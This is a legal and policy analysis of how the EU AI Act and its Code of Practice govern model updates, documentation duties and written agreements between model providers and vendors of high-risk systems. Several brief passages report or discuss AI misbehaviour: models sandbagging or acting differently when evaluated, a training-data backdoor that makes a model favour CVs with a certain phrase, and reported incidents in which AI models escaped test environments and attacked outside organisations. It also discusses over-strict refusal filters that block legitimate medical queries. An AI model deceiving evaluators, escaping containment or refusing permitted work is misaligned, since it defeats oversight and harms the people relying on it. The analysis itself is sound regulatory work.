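Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation (Measure 7.2). After release, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, for example when more users get access (Measure 1.2).

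Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's explanation. This could be a material change in the model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use. It could also be a change in how customers use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, or a better test showing that the original assessment was wrong.

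The signatory then has to repeat the full assessment, which means identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

| Event | Duty | Time limit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release | 1.2, 7.7 |
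| The provider deliberately makes a change that materially undermines its explanation | Full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change | 7.6 |
| Something else materially undermines the explanation | Full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time | 7.6 |
| The model remains among the provider's most capable on the market | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions | 1.2, 7.6 |
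| The provider approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days | 7.7 |

The six-month rule does not apply if the model has not changed, or if the provider will release a more capable one within a month. A provider can send a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider immediately supplies a shorter interim report.

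The provider decides, at least at first, whether a change is material. Training a model to break into computer networks is clearly a material change. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic came before the Code, but a similar update today would be harder to classify. The GPT-4o update changed how the model tended to behave with a very large number of users, and the Code mentions public mental health as a possible area of systemic risk, but flattery is not obviously a "strategic" distortion of anyone's beliefs. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so it might have had no grounds to update its report until after the release.

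### Relying on an earlier version

A provider can do less work on a version that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, an earlier version can serve as the reference model if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has the report on it. A model released before the Code's publication can also qualify without that assessment. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

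The provider compares the two versions separately for each systemic risk. The new version qualifies if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen
- the new version scores no higher on quick tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
- the provider knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially

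A version that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent outsiders. If it qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly update. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

A vendor could easily misunderstand the phrase "similarly safe or safer", which refers to systemic risk and not to how accurate the vendor's tool will be. Suppose the model provider releases a smaller, cheaper version that scores slightly lower on every test. This version could qualify because a less capable model is usually less useful to an attacker. But it may also be worse at understanding an unusual career history, and the vendor of a screening tool has to show that its tool is accurate enough.

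### Incident reports

The danger of a change may become clear only after release. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a signatory's first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The deadlines run from the day the signatory learns of its model's involvement, and they apply even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
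|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

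The last category could include unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool. If a model update caused the tool to reject applicants because of their ethnicity, the model provider might have to report it within 15 days of finding out. But the provider would probably not find out on its own, because it usually doesn't know who was invited to an interview. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for companies that build on their models to report incidents, but a vendor can report a fall in accuracy for group B only if it has tested for one.

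### Why passing the assessment does not protect a particular system

The systemic-risk assessment examines whether a model's capabilities could cause large-scale harm, whereas a conformity assessment covers errors and effects on rights in a particular use, which the model provider does not have to test. The Code's preamble describes the chapter as relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The Code does instruct signatories to consider the software that customers are likely to build around a model, but as part of assessing systemic risk.

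Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar imbalance in the rules for AI agents. They say the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act deals poorly with whether agents do their tasks reliably and make fair decisions.

The two kinds of assessment treat refusals differently. Under the Code, evaluators must watch for refusals because they can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, so Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix them during testing. But when a hospital uses the model, a refusal can itself be harmful.

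Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The model provider then tightens its filter on questions about chemical weapons. Some pesticides affect the body in much the same way as nerve agents, so the filter might block a nurse's description of a poisoned farm worker. Even if this happened to only 3 patients in every 1,000, they could be among those who most needed urgent treatment. The stricter filter might well be justified as protection against chemical attacks, but it would still make the hospital's system worse.

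This example is hypothetical, but the Code's preamble addresses the general problem. It encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and says this takes more technical effort than blunter methods. However, the Code's examples of acceptable safeguards still include filtering a model's answers and training it to refuse requests or give unhelpful responses.

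A model can also become better for a high-risk system while becoming more dangerous in general. Suppose a new version raises the screening tool's accuracy for group B from 86% to 91%, but can also break into company networks that the previous version could not. The vendor would want the new version, but the model's provider may have to hold it back, because under Measure 4.2 a signatory may not release a model until it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The vendor would then have to keep the less fair version for longer, or accept the new one with filters that might block the CVs of security specialists.

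Neither assessment would be mistaken, but the vendor can't use the provider's favourable assessment as evidence that its own tool is accurate or fair.

### Risks that every system inherits

The systemic-risk rules still protect high-risk systems in some ways, and the case for them is strongest for problems that vendors can't find themselves. For example, someone might tamper with a model's training data so that the model gives top marks to any CV containing a certain phrase. The vendor could test the tool on 10,000 ordinary applications without noticing the problem. The Code requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering and to restrict who can change unreleased parameters.

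Tests for loss of control are also relevant. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately performing worse. A model that recognised tests and behaved unusually well in them would be just as troublesome for a hiring vendor, because the vendor's test results would be poor evidence of how the tool treats real applicants. The model provider is much better placed than the vendor to check whether the model behaves in roughly the same way when nobody is testing it.

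Incident reports could reveal a pattern across many products. If an update caused one missed diagnosis at each of five hospitals, each hospital might dismiss its case as bad luck. The model provider and the AI Office would be more likely to see the connection, provided the hospitals or their vendors reported the cases. Signatories also have to investigate the causes of serious incidents, which a vendor without access to the model's parameters could hardly do.

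These protections can weaken as a model gets older. The Code's security commitment stops applying to a model once any openly downloadable model surpasses its capabilities. This makes sense for preventing cyberattacks, since a criminal has little reason to steal a model inferior to a free one. But someone who wants to manipulate hiring decisions would target the model the screening tool uses, even if more capable ones are available. A vendor that keeps a pinned version for a long time could therefore end up relying on a model that the Code's security commitment no longer covers. Article 55 would still require adequate protection as long as the model carried systemic risk.

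### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

If a provider's own measures are not enough, the Commission can intervene. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, mitigate a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

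The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from its users or disabling it. The distinction is hard to apply to a model behind an API, because the provider supplies it again with every request. Withdrawing such a model could therefore cut off existing customers as well as new ones. If the model were openly available, the provider could take down the download page but couldn't delete the copies that vendors already had.

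A sudden withdrawal of the model would affect the screening tool on the day the API stopped responding. The vendor could suspend the tool and have recruiters read the CVs themselves. The vendor could also switch to another company's model, but the tool might need a new conformity assessment first.

The consequences could be much worse in a hospital. The manufacturer of a diagnostic system might need a notified body to assess a replacement model, and the hospital's staff may no longer be used to working without the system. Withdrawing a model immediately to prevent a possible cyberattack could therefore harm patients straight away. If the model were already attacking hospitals, withdrawing it immediately might still be right.

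In less urgent cases, the Commission could restrict the model instead. It might ask the provider to stop accepting new customers, or to disable the dangerous tools while continuing to serve hospitals. The requirement that measures be appropriate allows this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which governs the Commission's evaluations and proceedings, requires it to consider "all the interests concerned" when it sets a time limit. Those should include the interests of patients and applicants, but the regulation doesn't guarantee vendors a transition period.

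A provider might also withdraw a model without a request from the Commission. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find that its systemic risks are unacceptable or will soon become so. Vendors therefore need a plan for losing access to the model they build on, even if the Commission rarely uses Article 93.

### How the Commission evaluates a model

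The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The Commission adopts a decision specifying what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for any level of access the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation.
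2. The Commission tests the model itself or appoints independent experts. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with the provider, or with other providers, in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it doubts their independence.
3. If the Commission suspects an infringement, it can open formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. Before imposing one, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages.
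4. The Commission either adopts a decision or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, among other things, the model's systemic risks change significantly, so an update could revive an old investigation.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The provision does not require the Commission to warn the companies whose products depend on the model.

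Those companies can report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 themselves, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The vendor of the screening tool would have to give its name and reasons, and if its complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to hear its views before closing them. But a model update that makes the tool less fair does not by itself breach those articles, so the vendor would need evidence of something else, such as a missing assessment.

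### Enforcement so far

The first known enforcement steps concern hacking by AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

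On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

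Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was a research model used only inside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from the development of models with systemic risk as well as from their release and use. The Commission's guidelines could also support it if an internal model counted as a version of one already on sale.

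The outcome could affect how carefully providers test new versions before release. But the incidents are about containing a model during testing, so the cases may not determine when an update to a released model requires a new assessment under Measure 7.6.

The AI Office may also struggle to check how providers apply that measure. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a later report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise GPAI models. With fewer staff, the AI Office would find it hard to check whether providers were right to treat an update as immaterial, especially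 since such an update produces no new report.

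## What model providers must tell system providers

Signatories of the Code of Practice send their Model Reports to the AI Office, not to the companies that build on their models. The vendor of the screening tool has to rely on two other provisions for information about a new version. Article 53(1)(b), which already applies, requires model providers to document their models for companies that build on them. Article 25(4), which will apply together with the high-risk rules, requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers. Neither provision mentions advance notice of a model change.

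### Documentation under Article 53

Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents:

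- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of AI system that can integrate it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format of inputs and outputs, and their maximum size
- the technical means of integrating the model, including how it interacts with other hardware and software
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider curated it

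The 2026 Omnibus left both provisions unchanged. Most of the items describe what the model is and how to connect to it, so they cover only some of what a vendor will want to know after an update.

| What a company building on the model may want to know | Does Annex XII require it? |
|---|---|
| Can the model still accept inputs of the same length and format? | Yes |
| Does the acceptable use policy still allow hiring? | Yes |
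| How often does the new version make mistakes, overall or for group B? | No |
| How do its answers differ from the previous version's? | No |
| Has the provider tightened a filter or compressed the model? | Not specifically |
| When will the provider retire the old version? | No |
| How much compute did the original training take? | No |

A company would need to know a model's training compute for the one-third test, but model providers have to record it in separate documentation for the authorities. They have to record the results of their evaluations there too.

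After an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, the documentation might hardly change. The architecture, the licence and the input formats presumably stayed the same. OpenAI's new training reward might have called for an edit to the description of the training data, but no item in Annex XII would have told customers that the model had started flattering people. (The duty did not yet apply at the time.)

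A vendor could argue that it is entitled to more information than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum and the documentation must also explain the model's limitations. If the model provider's own tests showed that a new version underrated foreign degrees, the provider would find it hard to justify leaving out that result. But the argument doesn't help the vendor if the provider never ran such a test, since Article 53 does not require the provider to test the model for hiring.

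Under Article 53(2), the provider of an openly licensed model does not have to supply the documentation if it publishes the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Updates and requests under the Code of Practice

The first commitment in the Code of Practice's transparency chapter, set out in *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, is to keep the model's documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that integrate the model. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to revise the documentation when its information changes, including for updated versions of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

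Under Measure 1.2, signatories publish contact details for requests. A company that builds on the model can get the current documentation and ask for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The signatory must respond within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances.

The right to ask for more information is valuable, but a signatory can revise its documentation without notifying anyone, so a vendor may not know there is something to ask about. Suppose a vendor notices that its tool's scores have dropped and asks the model provider whether the model has changed. If the vendor's customers receive 2,000 applications a week, the tool could score another 4,000 applicants before the answer is due.

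Signatories must keep earlier editions of the documentation, but the measure requires them to supply only the latest one. A vendor should therefore save a copy with each conformity assessment, or it may be unable to tell what has changed.

The chapter includes a standard form showing who may receive each item. According to the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, national authorities can obtain information through the AI Office, but only what is strictly necessary to check a high-risk system built on another provider's model. A regulator examining the screening tool could therefore learn things about the model that the tool's vendor does not know. Recipients must keep the information confidential, which may limit what the vendor can pass on to employers.

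Companies that have not signed the transparency chapter must comply with Article 53 in some other way, and have not promised to answer requests within 14 days. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

The current wording of Article 25(4), reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

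The 2026 Omnibus changed only two words of this rule but added a fine for breaking it.

| | Before the 2026 Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | AI systems, tools, services, components and processes | The same, plus AI models |
| Written agreement | Required | Required |
| Free and open-source inputs | Exempt, except for GPAI models | Exempt, except for GPAI models |
| Specific fine under Article 99(4) | No | Yes, also for breaches of Article 25(2) |

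Adding "AI model" mostly confirmed what the text already implied. The earlier version, quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 25(4)*, exempted open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models". That exception would have made little sense unless models counted as components. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to the CERRE paper on evolving systems, Schnurr (2026) also read the old wording as covering models.

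The new wording makes it unclear whether small open-source models that are not general-purpose, such as one that only recognises job titles, are still exempt. They used to be exempt as components, but the rule now lists AI models separately from components, and the exemption still lists only tools, services, processes and components. Under a literal reading, the developer of a free job-title recogniser might need a written agreement with every hiring vendor that uses it. This was probably not the intention, and the words "other than general-purpose AI models" still suggest that other models are exempt.

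Article 99(4), which sets fines for breaches of listed duties, previously covered the duties of importers, distributors and deployers, among others, but not those in Article 25. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a new entry adds the obligations of "providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4). Article 25(2) concerns the original provider of a system that another company takes over. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and mid-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

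The vendor can be fined too, because Article 25(4) requires both sides to make an agreement. A small vendor may have no choice but to accept a large developer's standard terms. If those terms don't cover the information the vendor needs, both companies may be in breach, although only the developer could have changed the terms. An authority should take this into account when it decides whom to fine.

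The fine under the new entry in Article 99(4) might not apply to some suppliers. Only companies that supply AI systems or GPAI models count as providers, and "operators" are providers, deployers, importers and a few others. A company that sells only training data, or a specialised model that is neither general-purpose nor a system, seems to be neither a provider nor an operator. It would still need a written agreement.

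The amendment seems to have come from the European Parliament. The Commission's published summary of its original proposal mentions no change to these duties. On 12 March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to GPAI model providers and to make breaches punishable. A committee vote was due six days later, before negotiations with the member states. Both changes are in the final regulation of 8 July, but none of its 47 recitals explains them. This makes it harder to tell whether lawmakers wanted to impose new duties on model providers or only to clarify existing ones.

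A vendor that downloads an open-source GPAI model may never have any contact with its developer, yet Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them. The simplest solution would be for the developer to publish standard terms with the licence, stating what information and help it offers. The agreement could matter a lot to the vendor, because the developer of an open-source model without systemic risk is usually exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53. The vendor is less exposed to sudden changes, though, since the developer cannot alter a copy that runs on the vendor's own servers.

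### Is there a duty to announce a model change?

The Act does not expressly require a model provider to tell a system provider about a model change in advance. The amended Article 25(2) lists documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing as things a system's original provider may owe its successor. Article 25(4) has no such list. A model provider could argue that lawmakers would have included notice of changes if they had wanted it. A system provider could reply that the phrase "necessary information" in Article 25(4) is broad enough that no list was needed.

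The vendor's argument has four steps:

1. If a new model version substantially modifies the tool, the vendor must reassess the tool before offering it with that version.
2. This applies even if the model provider imposes the change.
3. The vendor can't test the new version beforehand unless it knows that the version is coming.
4. Advance notice is therefore part of the information the vendor needs to comply with the Act, and the written agreement must provide for it.

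This seems right for a vendor whose tool calls a general model name. It is less convincing if the provider also offers pinned versions, because the provider can argue that a vendor wanting stability should have used one. Even then, the vendor needs to know when the pinned version will be retired. Some providers' commercial terms promise this notice, but a provider can withdraw the promise by changing its terms, so it is less secure than a legal duty.

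The argument also doesn't establish how much notice is enough. A day would satisfy the third step in theory, but nobody could run 10,000 past applications through the tool, examine the results for each group and complete a new assessment in that time. If notice is meant to allow testing, its length should depend on how long the testing takes. For software that needs a notified body, this could be many months, and few model providers would want to promise that much notice.

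As a useful minimum, Schnurr proposes that suppliers must share everything relevant to compliance that the system provider "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means". The vendor can measure its tool's error rate for group B itself, so it probably cannot demand that figure from the model provider. But it cannot find out by itself what the model provider plans to release next month. By this test, the date of a coming change is more clearly necessary than most of the performance data vendors might want.

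Schnurr also distinguishes between "pull", where the system provider requests information, and "push", where the supplier sends it unprompted. Push suits updates that could affect risk, because the system provider may not know there is anything to request. But it requires suppliers to maintain a channel to every provider of a high-risk system that uses their product. This does not seem very demanding for model providers, if they already email their customers about invoices.

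The paper suggests what suppliers might share for each high-risk requirement. These suggestions are starting points for discussion and cover all kinds of inputs. The right-hand column below applies them to the screening tool.

| Requirement | What a supplier might share | How it could help after a version swap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Known risks, safeguards and the scope of testing | The vendor can concentrate on risks the provider did not test for |
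| Data governance (Article 10) | Data quality measures, known gaps and results of bias assessments | New gaps may explain errors about particular groups |
| Logging (Article 12) | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to relevant ones | Logs may reveal when the model changed |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Average performance, variation between contexts and over time, likely causes of deterioration | The vendor can choose better test cases |
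| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Newly identified risks, limitations and patches | The vendor can look for the same problem in its own tool |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents in other systems that use the same input | The vendor can act before its own customers report harm |

None of these suggestions includes notice before a change takes effect. Schnurr wants suppliers to share updates and patches "when they become available", which would be too late for a vendor whose tool switches to the new version immediately. An agreement modelled on these suggestions would need an extra clause requiring advance notice.

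The logging requirement could give vendors a right to find out about model changes afterwards. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events that help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. For a tool that depends on an external model, the most obvious such event is a change of model version. A vendor can hardly record that change if the model provider's responses don't identify the version. The provider could easily include an exact version identifier in every response, and the vendor could then compare scores from before and after the change.

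It is also unclear whether a model provider that promises notice and then fails to give it breaches Article 25(4). The article requires the two companies to "specify" the necessary information in their agreement. On a narrow reading, they comply by signing a suitable contract, and a model provider that ignores it breaches only the contract. On a broader reading, the model provider must also supply the information. The broader reading is better, because Recital 88, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, describes suppliers as providing the information by written agreement, and the article's stated purpose is to enable the system provider to comply, which an unkept promise doesn't do. Still, a regulator that wanted to fine a model provider for an unannounced update would first have to establish that the broader reading is correct.

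Vendors relying on the grace period for older systems have no high-risk duties yet, so it is hard to argue that they need information to comply with such duties. They might therefore have no right under Article 25(4) to advance notice of a new model version, even though it could end the grace period immediately. They could still request documentation under Article 53(1)(b), which applies whether or not the tool is high-risk.

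### Trade secrets and excessive requests

Model providers have legitimate reasons not to tell their customers everything. A detailed account of how a provider trained a new version could help competitors, and a precise description of a safety filter could help people get around it. Article 53(1)(b) expressly preserves trade secret protection. Article 25 is less clear, because its clause on trade secrets mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4. Recital 88 partly fills the gap by saying that suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets".

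Schnurr proposes matching the channel to the sensitivity of the information. Suppliers could publish general facts about an input, stating which versions of the input those facts apply to. They could share performance data and test procedures with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material, such as internal procedures or security weaknesses, could go to a regulator or to a trusted third party that checks it and reports back.

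Schnurr acknowledges a legal difficulty with the last channel. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to enable the system provider to comply, so giving information to a regulator instead changes who benefits from the duty. A third party's report might also be too general to be useful. If an auditor certifies that a new version is secure, for example, the vendor still doesn't know whether its filter will reject the CVs of penetration testers.

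Secrecy should rarely be a serious obstacle to disclosing model changes. The vendor mainly needs to know when the model will change and roughly how. A message such as "from 1 March, a stricter filter will apply to text about hacking" would give the vendor enough information to test its system on security specialists' CVs before March, without revealing the model's parameters or the filter's exact rules.

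Schnurr is also concerned that suppliers could receive too many broad or speculative requests. A supplier should be able to decline a request that is not necessary for a specific duty under the Act, or that goes beyond the state of the art. Popular models have a very large number of business customers, so even reasonable requests add up. This is a good reason for providers to publish version changes and test results once instead of answering each vendor separately. But it does little to justify keeping quiet about changes, because an announcement to all customers takes about the same effort however many there are.

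### Models that arrive through an intermediary

So far the vendor has dealt directly with the model's developer, but many companies do not. Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry host models from several developers, and a vendor that uses such a service may have a contract only with the host. Other vendors build on a product that already contains another company's model. For example, Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT models, so a company that built a hiring tool on Copilot would be two steps away from OpenAI.

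Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the system provider:

- **Directly:** each supplier, including the model's developer, makes an agreement with the system provider and sends it information.
- **Step by step:** the developer informs the host or intermediate company, which passes the information on to the system provider.

The wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct route, because it mentions only agreements between the system provider and its suppliers. But a system provider can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and a model developer may not know that its model is used in a hiring tool. Recital 88 refers to inputs that the system provider has "incorporated", which might exclude suppliers further up the chain. Schnurr therefore prefers the step-by-step route, which uses existing contracts and can adapt as suppliers change.

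Schnurr would also limit the duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider "concerning that system". Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had such a contract and knowingly accepted a high-risk use, for example by marketing its product for hiring.

The strongest argument for this limit comes from AI agents that look things up while they work. Suppose the screening tool used an agent that searched the web to check whether an applicant's former employer existed. The search engine's operator would not know that its results affected a hiring decision. Requiring a written agreement with every website the agent might visit would be absurd, and Schnurr reasonably worries that such a rule would extend high-risk duties across much of the digital economy.

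But the same limit could remove the duty where the vendor most needs it. If the vendor gets its model through a cloud host, the developer has no direct contract with the vendor, so it would owe the vendor nothing under Article 25(4). The host would have a duty but might not know what the developer had changed. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what the developer must tell the host, and leaves this to their contract and to future guidance. If the contract doesn't require notice, the developer has no duty to disclose an update, and the host can't tell the vendor about it.

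The words "concerning that system" could leave even direct customers uncovered. Most vendors accept a developer's standard API terms, which don't mention any particular product. A developer could argue that such a contract concerns access to a model, not a hiring tool, and that Article 25(4) therefore doesn't apply.

Schnurr's limit is also hard to reconcile with the treatment of open-source models. Lawmakers deliberately excluded open GPAI models from the exemption for free components. Developers of open models hardly ever have a contract about a particular downstream system, so the limit would leave this exclusion with almost no effect. Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026, before the Omnibus amendment added AI models to the text and introduced a fine for breaches. The limit would undercut both changes by letting many model providers avoid the duty.

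Schnurr offers a better criterion elsewhere in the paper, when discussing which requests are reasonable: the more an input influences the system's risks, the more information its supplier should have to share. This criterion could also help decide which suppliers are covered. It would clearly cover the supplier of the model that scores every applicant, whoever hosts it, but not the owner of a website that the agent visits once. Information could still be passed along step by step, as long as the developer had to start the process.

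Article 53(1)(b) already closes part of the gap, because it protects companies that integrate a model whether or not they have a contract with its developer. A vendor that uses a cloud host can contact a developer that has signed the Code and expect an answer within 14 days. The vendor cannot use this route to demand technical access or notice of changes it has not yet heard about.

A vendor could also require a cloud host to keep a particular version of the model available for a fixed period, forward the developer's announcements, and report any changes the host makes itself, such as compressing the model. The host's changes are easy to overlook because the developer may not know about them and would not mention them in its documentation.

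Microsoft, one of the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, hosts other developers' models and would benefit from a narrow duty.

### Guidance and model terms

The AI Office could settle many of these questions. Article 25(4) allows it to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between system providers and their suppliers, and Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25. In December 2025 the Commission announced that the AI Office would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still referred to guidelines on provider and deployer obligations as a future project. Neither the guidelines on Article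 25 nor the model terms seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The EU has one set of template clauses for AI contracts, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains that they are for public bodies that buy AI systems. A city council could adapt them to buy the screening tool, but they do not govern the contract between the tool's vendor and the developer of its model. The Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position.

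Template contract terms would be especially useful to small vendors, which have little chance of negotiating their own. The terms could set a minimum notice period, require an exact version identifier with every answer, and require cloud hosts to pass on what developers tell them. They would be voluntary, so a large model provider could refuse them, but it would then have to explain to a regulator how its own terms gave vendors the information they needed.

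## Preparing for model changes: planned changes, fixed versions and retesting

A vendor has to decide fairly quickly whether a new model version means its tool needs a new conformity assessment, however much notice it gets. This decision is much easier if the vendor planned for the change when it first assessed the tool.

### Planning a change in the first assessment

Some high-risk systems continue to learn after launch. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial conformity assessment and documented it under point 2(f) of Annex IV. That point requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

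A version swap probably falls outside this exemption, so the vendor would have to rely on the phrase "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). Lawyers could read that phrase narrowly or broadly.

On the narrow reading, planning a change can exempt it from a new assessment only in systems that learn. A vendor that had planned a model swap would still need a new assessment whenever the swap affected compliance. The argument for this reading is that lawmakers would have had little reason to write a separate exemption for learning systems if any provider could exempt a change by planning it.

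On the broad reading, every provider can plan changes. The separate exemption only removes doubt about learning systems, which may change thousands of times without anyone deciding on each one.

The broad reading seems right, because the definition in Article 3(23) covers all high-risk systems and doesn't mention learning. Point 2(f) doesn't mention it either, nor does Article 13, which requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that describe any changes they have determined in advance. Schnurr seems to take the same view in the CERRE paper's hospital example, where the risk-score update is probably exempt because its vendor had planned it. The 2026 Omnibus did not settle the question. It rewrote Article 43(3), as the Future of Life Institute's copy shows, but did not change Article 43(4) or Article 3(23).

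A vendor relying on the broad reading should still write the description that point 2(f) requires, since a regulator is unlikely to accept that a vendor foresaw a change it never wrote down. The vendor also has to write it in time for the initial conformity assessment, which both provisions refer to. A plan written a year after launch would therefore probably need a new assessment before the vendor could use it.

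Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. For example, the vendor of the screening tool could assess it with three existing models before launch. This would cost more upfront, but the vendor could later switch between the three models without arguing about whether it had foreseen the switch.

### Planning for a model that does not exist yet

The vendor will eventually need a model that nobody has released yet, and it may not learn which one until shortly before the switch. Microsoft, which hosts models in its Foundry cloud service, waits until 90 to 120 days before a model's retirement to select the official replacement, in case a better option appears.

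A sensible plan for replacing the model would describe the kind of replacement allowed, the tests the vendor will run and the results the new version has to achieve. The vendor could then fairly claim to have foreseen the change, because it assessed in advance how the tool would have to perform with any new model. If a plan had to name the new version, most vendors that use commercial models could never plan a swap. But a plan containing only the line "we may replace the model with a better one" would allow almost any swap.

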